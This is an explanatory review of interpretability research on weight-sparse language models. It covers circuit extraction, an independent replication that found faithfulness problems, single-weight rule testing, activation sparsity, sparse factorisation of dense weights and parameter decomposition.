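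Gao and colleagues give only a rough diagram of this circuit and call its parts partially interpretable. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels, which have 100 connections to the rest of the network. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial but still predictive of what the model does. The example comes from a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`, so it is weak evidence about how the model tracks names in general.

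The three circuits come from two models, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, a guide to the released code. The string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million total weights, which was trained somewhat differently from the published method. The other two come from a model with 475 million total weights.

| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Their connections to the network | Could one trace it without the task's data? |
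|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Closing a list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Probably not |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

The last column gives the researchers' opinion, which they did not test. They picked these three circuits for looking simple, so the results are weak evidence about the other 17 tasks. The circuits for those tasks meet the target loss, but that doesn't mean a person has understood them.

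### Neurons with several jobs and signals with several levels

In the sparse models' circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They offer two possible reasons. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be the most efficient arrangement, in which case more training would not remove it. Alternatively, the models may still be too narrow, with thousands of channels where millions might be necessary.

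Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, whereas the argument from fan-in to a short logical formula assumed that neurons exchange only zeros and ones. Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, depending on whether its activation was above or below a threshold, and retuned the values to limit the damage. The circuits could still do some tasks, but the average task loss rose to between about 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, which corresponds to a typical probability of 78% to 61% for the right answer.

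The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones tended to be easier to reduce to two values, and they also had smaller circuits. With total size held constant, however, models with fewer nonzero weights were harder to reduce, probably because a model with few connections has to send more information through each one. If so, the sparsest models have the fewest edges to read, but each edge takes more explaining, which counting edges or weights doesn't capture.

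A person can understand a node that takes more than two values. One node in the list circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. It is easy to describe, but a logical formula would need more than one true-or-false variable to represent it.

### Compute and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

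A network with a thousandth of the connections takes more compute because chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so the software usually multiplies by all the zeros too, and a wide sparse model takes as much compute to run as a dense one of the same width. When fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, the slower units are the better choice, but Gao and colleagues' training software could not take advantage of this. Their method also calculates a gradient for every zero weight and wastes capacity on neurons that die.

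Better software and training methods could fix some of this inefficiency. They think the rest would remain, because even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring that can connect any number to any other. They conclude that nobody will train a leading model this way. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online comment on the method, calls the inefficiency "terrible" but sees it as a trade-off for being certain that a weight of exactly zero leaves no faint interaction to explain.

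Besides cost, interpretability is an obstacle to larger models. Gao and colleagues report difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this problem as unsolved in November 2026. The models in the main scaling experiments had at most 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a series of readable models. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, nearly all of them nonzero.

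Their other plan is to explain only a carefully chosen part of a model, for instance by training a sparse model to mirror a dense one only on text that involves deception or refusals. Even then the circuits could be enormous, since each node is a single neuron or channel, and people would probably need automated help to read them. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case sparse training could remove every unnecessary connection and still leave a circuit too large for anyone to understand.

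## Independent tests of weight-sparse language models

Gao and colleagues trained the sparse models, chose the tasks and designed the search that found the circuits. Other researchers have since checked whether such circuits match what the models do, and whether individual weights can be interpreted on ordinary text as well as on a chosen task.

### The same method on English stories

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens from SimpleStories, a collection of short stories.

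| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

He used three tasks. In the first, the model has to choose the pronoun that follows a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the second, the prompt contains two names and the pronoun has to match the first, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the third, the model has to end a sentence with either a question mark or a full stop.

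On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori had kept only sentences that the dense model already punctuated correctly, which may have helped the dense model on this task.

Drori measured a circuit by its number of nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, which favours sparse models. On this point, the replication is therefore better evidence than the original. Drori's result also contrasts with Zhang's vision transformers, in which pruning after ordinary training did not reduce the number of nodes. However, Drori's comparison is confounded because the models differ in their number of nonzero weights and the sparse ones are at least eight times wider.

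The circuits also looked readable. In the question-mark circuit, an attention head takes a positive value from question words such as "do" and a negative value from pronouns, and it attends more to earlier tokens. If the earlier of two words gets 0.6 of the attention and the later one 0.4, and "do" has a value of +1 and "you" a value of −1, then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2, so the sign depends on which word came first. Drori suspects that this account is missing something, because the head's attention only roughly declines with position.

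### What a mask can do by itself

A circuit search leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns only a mask, which selects the parts to keep. Earlier research on image classifiers had shown that learning a mask alone can account for a surprising amount of a model's performance.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting values and trained only a mask that selected which weights to keep. The mask raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, to 95.3%. Accuracy rose to 98.0% after the researchers replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaled the surviving weights, compared with 97.7% for a normally trained network. On small colour photographs, the best masked network reached 76.5% and its normally trained counterpart 78.3%.

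Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every weight a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and trained the scores. The remaining 20.6 million untrained weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Masks also worked better in wider networks, even when the number of remaining weights was held constant, because there were more subsets to choose from.

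To see why, suppose one connection in the target network has a weight of 0.37, and the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. About one random weight in 100 falls within 0.01 of the target, so among a few hundred candidates, at least one is probably close enough for a mask to keep. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) used an argument of this kind to prove that, with high probability, a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given ReLU network of half its depth, provided the target's weights are bounded.

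Their theorem covers masks that remove single weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues show that removing whole neurons is much weaker, because it can do no more than training the output weights on top of random neurons, which is not enough to approximate even a single ReLU neuron efficiently. The circuit searches remove nodes, so they have less freedom than the results on random networks suggest, but they search models whose nodes already carry useful signals.

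A commenter on Drori's post objected that anyone who sorts through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that screws are still informative about their purpose. The objection is partly right, because masks that work on random networks don't prove that circuits in trained models are fictitious. Still, the existence of such masks means that good performance by the masked model is weak evidence that the full model works the same way.

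### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori tested this danger by changing the correct answers in the first pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the nonsensical answer a typical probability above 95% among all words in the vocabulary, not just two candidates.

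The ordinary pronoun task needs about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The real behaviour is easier to find than the invented one, which Drori calls somewhat reassuring. But the invented task's circuit is still very small at 30 nodes, and a researcher who saw only its size and loss might mistake it for a real discovery.

The choice of nodes can hold far more information than this task requires. In a model with 10,000 nodes, choosing 30 would take about 290 bits, while listing the right answers for the task's ten names takes 10. The search probably needed much less than that, since the model already distinguishes male from female names. The search only had to find nodes through which that distinction happened to make the wrong words more likely.

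This also complicates the comparison between sparse and dense models. Drori's sparse models are wider, so the search had more nodes to choose from, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that extra choice improves masked networks. The extra nodes could account for part of the sparse models' advantage in circuit size. Running the nonsense task on each model would give a baseline for how small a circuit the search can produce when there is no real behaviour to find.

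### How a circuit can differ from its model

Drori next compared circuits for the real tasks with the models they came from. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. This head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit, because the search discarded all the nodes that compute its queries and keys.

The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and near zero on everything else. With ten tokens, the name gets a tenth of the attention, and the other nine tokens add almost nothing. The full model needs attention to locate the name, so the circuit omits an essential step. Mean ablation would also make the attention uniform, since a key fixed at its average gives every token the same score.

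Other nodes changed their roles. One node is positive on male names in the full model, but in the circuit it is negative on female names. Discarding a single input could have this effect. Suppose the node adds two signals, one that is −1 for female names and one that is +1 for any name:

| Name | Both signals (full model) | First signal only (circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1 | 0 |
| Female | 0 | −1 |

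In this invented case, the node distinguishes the names equally well before and after, and only its label is wrong. Two of Drori's other examples are more serious. A node in one circuit indicates whether the first name in the prompt is female and pushes the answer accordingly, but in the full model its value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. Another node detects questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Labels based on the circuits would therefore misdescribe what these nodes do in the full model.

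### One hundred searches for one task

A circuit can also be wrong about prompts that were not used in the search. For the task with two names, Drori ran the search only on prompts where the names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts but disagree when the genders match.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
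| leo, then mia | him | him | him |
| rita, then alex | her | her | her |
| leo, then peter | him | her | him |
| mia, then rita | her | him | her |

The full model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and prompt orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, as the second rule predicts.

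The search rewarded only low loss and few nodes, so it could not distinguish between the two rules. Adding same-gender prompts would fix this case, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour won't know which prompts to add. The runs also had identical settings, so one circuit from one run is poor evidence even when it meets its target.

Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did better by this standard, since it correctly predicted two kinds of mistake that the full model makes, though it is only one circuit.

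### Amplification by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which divides a model's activations by a measure of their overall size, may be part of the problem. Zhang limited its effect when comparing circuits in vision transformers, and Drori examined how it could help a circuit score misleadingly well.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, and the activations have an overall size of 10. Dividing the total by this size gives a signal of 0.2. Now suppose a circuit keeps two of these nodes and discards nearly everything else, which reduces the overall size to 1. The two nodes add 0.2, which is still 0.2 after division. They now have the same effect as all 20 nodes had in the full model, where these two contributed only 0.02.

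Drori confirmed that activations just before the final normalisation are smaller in the pruned models. He then froze the divisors by running the full model on each batch of prompts, saving the numbers it divided by, and using those numbers in the circuit. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts.

Freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits with frozen divisors did better in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model with 1,024. He had tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could have affected every run. He still favours freezing the divisors because it blocks an obvious way to cheat.

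### Whether the search or the model is at fault

Drori blames the search and writes that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. He showed that this way of extracting circuits can mislead, not that a sparse model is harder to understand than a dense one.

Drori's method also differed from that of Gao and colleagues, who replaced discarded nodes with their averages, whereas he set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. This surprised one commenter, whose own experiments had generally shown the opposite. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The failures he found therefore don't establish how often the original method goes wrong.

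Choosing a better measure of faithfulness is difficult. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits he checked scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere with no apparent meaning. He suspects they just keep the model's activations in their normal range, in which case a circuit that leaves them out might still be a good explanation.

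Another commenter pointed out that when many nodes are removed at once, their effects can cancel. If one discarded node adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. The commenter proposed removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset that damages the circuit most. The adversary would have to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The idea comes from parameter decomposition, a method for splitting weights into simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* develops this method with adversarial training.

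These difficulties also arise in models that are not sparse. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from its full model. Two of the three failed to behave like the model, including one for the original version of the two-name task that Drori simplified.

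*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of exactly the same size found by four automated search methods. On the two-name task, the circuits gave the same answer as the intact model on an average of 85.6% to 98.1% of new prompts, depending on the method, while a reference circuit did so on 99.0%. The method that did worst on this task did best on a task about completing code documentation, where its circuits agreed with the model 37.2% of the time and the reference circuit 34.0%. Circuit size therefore doesn't determine how well a circuit predicts the model, and even an accepted reference circuit can be a poor standard. The paper also found that ranking circuits by faithfulness alone can put a worse circuit first.

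Few other groups have published tests on sparse models they trained themselves. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained such models with Gao and colleagues' method, using three random seeds at each level of sparsity. It adopts their premise that sparse weights give smaller circuits, and studies how the level of sparsity affects conclusions about circuits after further training. Its main finding is that these conclusions depend on what researchers extract and how they compare it. This agrees with Drori's warning but is not a second replication.

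### Removing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights on general text, without searching for circuits. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an early stage of the project, when the goal was to write a short Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

In the finished method, a language model writes these functions. It sees the places where removing the weight changes the predictions most and proposes up to 100 rules, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". The method then scores each rule by removing the weight everywhere except at certain tokens:

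1. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight works only where the rule is true.
2. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight works only where the rule is false.

In symbols, if $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where rule $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0}.$$

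The inverse is calculated with the same formula, but with the weight restored where the rule is false. Suppose the intact loss is 2.0000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight where the rule is true brings the loss to 2.0001, so recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 90%. Restoring it instead where the rule is false brings the loss to 2.0008, so the inverse is 20%. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%, so this one passes.

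The rule must also be true at no more than half of all tokens. Otherwise, a rule that was nearly always true would pass by restoring the weight nearly everywhere. A rule that picks half the tokens at random would score about 50% on both measures and fail. Recovery can exceed 100%. It reached 122% for a weight whose rule was the word "as", because the weight's effect at other words ran slightly in the opposite direction.

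### Sparse and dense weights compared

The study sampled nonzero weights from four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The researchers tested each rule on text unseen by the model that wrote it, because a rule can happen to fit the text it was based on.

They also repeated the scoring on ten separate samples of text. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if it passed the test and its score was confidently above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight.

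| Model | Passes on unseen text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5% | 0.4% |

The first column matches the abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version of the study listed for ICML 2026. That abstract gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The later paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models. Both ends of that range are above the robust rates, so the range must be based on a more lenient criterion than the strictest test.

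The strict test is more informative because it removes passes due to chance, which were more common in dense models. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the researchers changed the text. In Pythia-70m only 47% did, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights depended on which text the researchers used.

Drori's two models are the best pair to compare because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's in the first column and more than six times as high in the second. But Drori's dense model has 128 channels and all his sparse ones have at least 1,024, so the extra width may account for some of the gap. The other two models differ even more, since one was trained on simple Python and the other on a broad mixture of text.

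### What the rules leave out

Most nonzero weights still have no explanation. Even in the best model, 85% failed the strict test, and 69% failed by the most favorable figure in the later abstract. The unexplained weights tend to be less important. Removing a weight changed the loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001, and most of the higher-impact weights in the sparse models were interpretable.

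Some of the failures come from limits on what the rules can express. One weight in the circuit that closes strings looked uninterpretable when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Its best score was −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the same weight scored 0.83 and passed. Python rules like these also can't easily express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the true rates may be higher.

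The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing that model shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more rules. The four models being compared stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Examining a neuron's weights individually can reveal more than labeling the neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and could be mistaken for a simple detector of them. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six respond to verbs of speech and raise the neuron's activity. Three respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it, and seven respond mainly to commas and full stops. Not all 20 rules describing these weights passed testing, and the one for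 "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of its weight's effect.

Even a rule that passes doesn't show what the weight computes. A weight that matters after `import` might promote likely module names, suppress unlikely ones or do something less direct, and the same rule would fit all three. Most rules also concern one token or its neighbours, so they don't describe how a model tracks something across a sentence.

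Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that can substitute for each other. If either of two connections is enough to perform a function, removing one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant. Finding such pairs means removing weights together, which brings back the problem of choosing which combinations to test.

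## Simple parts by other means: sparse activations, sparse factors and parameter decomposition

Weight-sparse language models are usually wider than ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues also limited how many activations could be nonzero. The extra width or the activation limit could itself make a model easier to read. One way to test this is to leave the weights dense, simplify something else, and see whether readable parts still appear.

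### Dense weights and eight active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but for each token all except the eight most active output zero. All the weights can be nonzero while only about one neuron in 1,000 fires, which is roughly the reverse of the proportions in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

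The interpretability test had a language model describe the passages that most activated a neuron. Using only this description, the model then classified 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was inactive. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over 100 neurons, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active on one token | Score |
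|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Activation-sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model eightfold raised the score by 0.06, which is within the margin of error, while limiting the active neurons at the same width raised it by 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore came from activation sparsity, and none of it can have come from zero weights. But the score measures only whether someone can say when a neuron fires, and a neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 probably has a narrower role to describe, whatever its connections.

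The circuits are small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserve more than 95% of this probability when all the others are set to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero leaves about 20% of it. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached 95% within the limit of 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Some circuits are incomplete. Three neurons are enough for the model to predict that a girl who has brushed her hair looks in the "mirror", but removing them leaves 90% of the probability, so the model must have other routes to the same word.

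The median of 12 neurons per circuit is hardly comparable to the 12 nodes of the quotation circuit. Each of these neuron circuits covers a single prompt, includes only neurons, and leaves the attention heads whole. The ten words about Jack can activate at most about 400 neurons in the first place. Every neuron also connects to all 256 residual channels for both input and output, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights between them, compared with nine connections in the quotation circuit. Activation sparsity can make neurons easy to label without reducing the number of connections a reader has to trace.

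The activation-sparse model also needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with about the same loss. But the required width grows slowly as the number of active neurons falls. Korznikov and colleagues estimate, from a curve fitted to 35 models, that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

They also used the model to test the idea that dense neurons are hard to label because they compress a larger sparse network. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. This result, based on features learned from real text, supports the account in "Toy Models of Superposition". However, the experiment forced the compression, so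 it cannot show that ordinary training causes it.

The sparse layer's true parts are known, so it can also be used to test methods that search dense networks for hidden parts. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. A transcoder also has few active units, but it learns to compute the layer's output from its input. The transcoder's output vectors matched those of the real neurons with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, and the autoencoder's averaged 0.46. Both methods had the right number of units, which would be unknown for an ordinary model.

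### Both kinds of sparsity in one model

Gao and colleagues varied activation sparsity while keeping the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between good predictions and small circuits, but too much made it worse. Activation sparsity therefore contributed to their results, but increasing it further could not replace weight sparsity.

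In the other direction, they found that a model with sparser weights could have more active nodes before those nodes became polysemantic. Weight sparsity thus seems to have part of the effect that a strict limit on activations has in Korznikov and colleagues' model. The two papers' results cannot be treated as one experiment, because one paper counts the edges in circuits for Python tasks and the other scores descriptions of neurons that respond to children's stories.

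### Zeros in the factors of a dense matrix

Both approaches require training a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing dense model and rewrite its weight matrices as products of two sparse ones. A small example, with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, is

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&3\\2&4&2&6\\2&1&1&1\\6&3&3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{W}
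=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{A}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&3\\2&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}.
$$

$W$ has 16 nonzero entries, and the two factors have 12 in total. The factors add two units between the inputs and the outputs. One combines the first two inputs, the other combines the last two, and each sends its result to all four outputs. Because $W$ has no zeros, counting them would not show that its inputs fall into two groups.

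Real matrices rarely factor exactly, so the method looks for the best approximation within a budget of $K$ nonzero entries:

$$
\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K.
$$

Here $h$ is the list of inputs that the layer receives on real text. In the example, deleting the 3 from $A$ sets the last row of $W$ to zero, which is a large error if every input matters equally. But if the fourth input is almost always zero in practice, the same deletion hardly changes the layer's output. Finding the best pair of factors is NP-hard, so the method improves one factor at a time while holding the other fixed.

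Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small and looked for circuits on four tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year. They ranked the new units by their estimated effect on the task, kept the top ones, and counted edges, meaning the nonzero entries in the chosen units' columns of $A$ and rows of $B$. At nearly equal loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders on all four tasks. A sparser version with a slightly higher loss kept the full score on the years task with 12,303 edges, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder.

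Much of this fifteenfold difference follows from how edges are counted. Each transcoder unit connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so it has 3,840 edges, and 184,320 edges amount to 48 units. The sparse factors average 768 edges per unit, a fifth as many, so only a factor of about three comes from needing fewer units.

The advantage in edges also appeared when Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in each of three Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and one in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion. In the largest model, fitting the factors took 2,048 tokens of text, while fitting the transcoders took at least 67 million. Results were more mixed when they replaced a whole block of neurons in GPT-2, including the matrices on both sides of the nonlinear function, because the transcoder did as well as the factors or better in several comparisons that counted units.

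As a control, Yan and colleagues tested whether splitting a matrix into units is enough by itself to reduce the number of edges in a circuit. They tried exact factorisations with dense factors, using the singular value decomposition and ten others based on random directions. These dense factorisations lost no accuracy, but their circuits needed more edges than circuits with sparse factors did. The saving in edges therefore depends on sparse connections and not on factorisation alone.

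Counting units is a harder test for the sparse factors than counting edges, because each dense unit has 3,840 edges by construction, while the sparse units average 1,536 at matched loss. The sparse factors still needed fewer units in most cases, but the dense ones were competitive on one task and at the easier targets on another. Sparsity therefore reduced the number of connections per unit more reliably than the number of units a circuit needs.

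The paper also replaces all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small with factored versions and compares the result with a model trained sparse from the start. Both models had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices, or 32% of the total. After brief retraining of its nonzero values, the factored model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the sparse-trained model. Their circuits were similar on two tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt its performance or even improved it.

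That is weak evidence against sparse training. The sparse-trained model kept far more of its weights than Gao and colleagues' models, had no limit on its activations, and completed only 58% of its planned training. The factored model also benefited from GPT-2's earlier training.

Yan and colleagues present weaker evidence about readability than about edges. They examined six units from the years circuit, using descriptions written by a language model, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. They also warn that the factors are not unique, so another run or another sample of text could produce different units.

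### Components that add up to the original weights

Parameter decomposition does without zeros altogether. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components and looks for components that the network can mostly do without on any particular input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It has three aims:

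1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on each input.
3. Each component is simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. The 4 × 4 matrix above has rank 2, and each of its two units contributes a product of rank 1.

The last two aims combine into a cost for each input $x$:

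$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the network needs that component for $x$ and 0 otherwise. Training uses a smooth substitute for the rank. The cost is a rough description length, measured in ranks instead of bits, for the machinery behind one answer.

The earlier network that stored five features in two dimensions shows how this works. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one for each feature, and usually no zeros. The matrix is the sum of five rank-1 components, each with one of the original columns and zeros everywhere else. An input with one feature present needs only one component, of rank 1, whereas the whole matrix has rank 2. An input with three features needs three components, with a total rank of 3, so splitting the matrix makes the description longer. The method relies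 on inputs that use only a few of a network's abilities at a time.

The first aim, that the components add up to the network's fixed weights, leaves the method less freedom to split a layer into ever finer parts. A transcoder lacks this constraint, so it can always add more specialised units to describe the same simple layer.

On the five-feature network, the method found five components whose columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues also decomposed their network that applies 100 functions using 50 neurons. They recovered a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. This shows that the method can separate functions that share neurons. It doesn't show that networks normally share neurons in this way, because Bhagat and colleagues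 later traced this network's advantage to accidentally mixed inputs.

The method was impractical for real models because each component could take as much memory as the whole network. It was also so sensitive to its settings that it often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and the five-feature case needed a special adjustment.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the approach needs by building each matrix from rank-1 subcomponents. It also trained a second network to predict which subcomponents matter at each token, and checked the predictions by randomly weakening those predicted to be unimportant.

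*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replaces some of this random weakening with an adversarial search for the most damaging combination, so that cancelling effects do not hide an important part. The method also penalizes subcomponents that are active too often, because a low-rank subcomponent can still perform several unrelated computations. If two such computations write their results in the same direction, the sum of their rank-1 matrices also has rank 1, so a penalty on rank does not separate them.

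The method found about 10,000 working subcomponents in a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, and an average token used 205 of them. The table shows how the model's predictions changed when only parts of the decomposition were kept. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
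|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those marked as important | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore capture much of the model's behaviour, but by this measure they discard most of what it gained from training. The decomposition is also not robust to an adversarial search for harmful combinations. After 20 steps of the search, the predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps they had diverged by 25. The paper argues that complete robustness might not be desirable, but it leaves open how much robustness a faithful explanation should have.

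Under the usual training objectives, the method balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders did. The advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders did worse when tested on a different objective. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter said the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

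The subcomponents tend to respond to coherent kinds of text, about as clearly as the units of a transcoder, so finding parts that people can label does not require zeros in the original weights. But a rank-1 subcomponent is simple only in a limited sense, because it consists of a column and a row with between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers in total. The 205 subcomponents used on one token contain at least 315,000 numbers, and all 10,000 contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The decomposition therefore gives a much shorter description of a single prediction but hardly shortens the description of the whole model, if at all.

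### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to use a weight-sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense model. While training the sparse model, they connected it to the dense one with a bridge before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

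Training penalises poor translations in both directions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and pass through a bridge to finish in the other, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's. A four-layer transformer has eight places to switch, so there are $2^8=256$ ways to combine the two models' layers, but training uses only hybrids that switch once.

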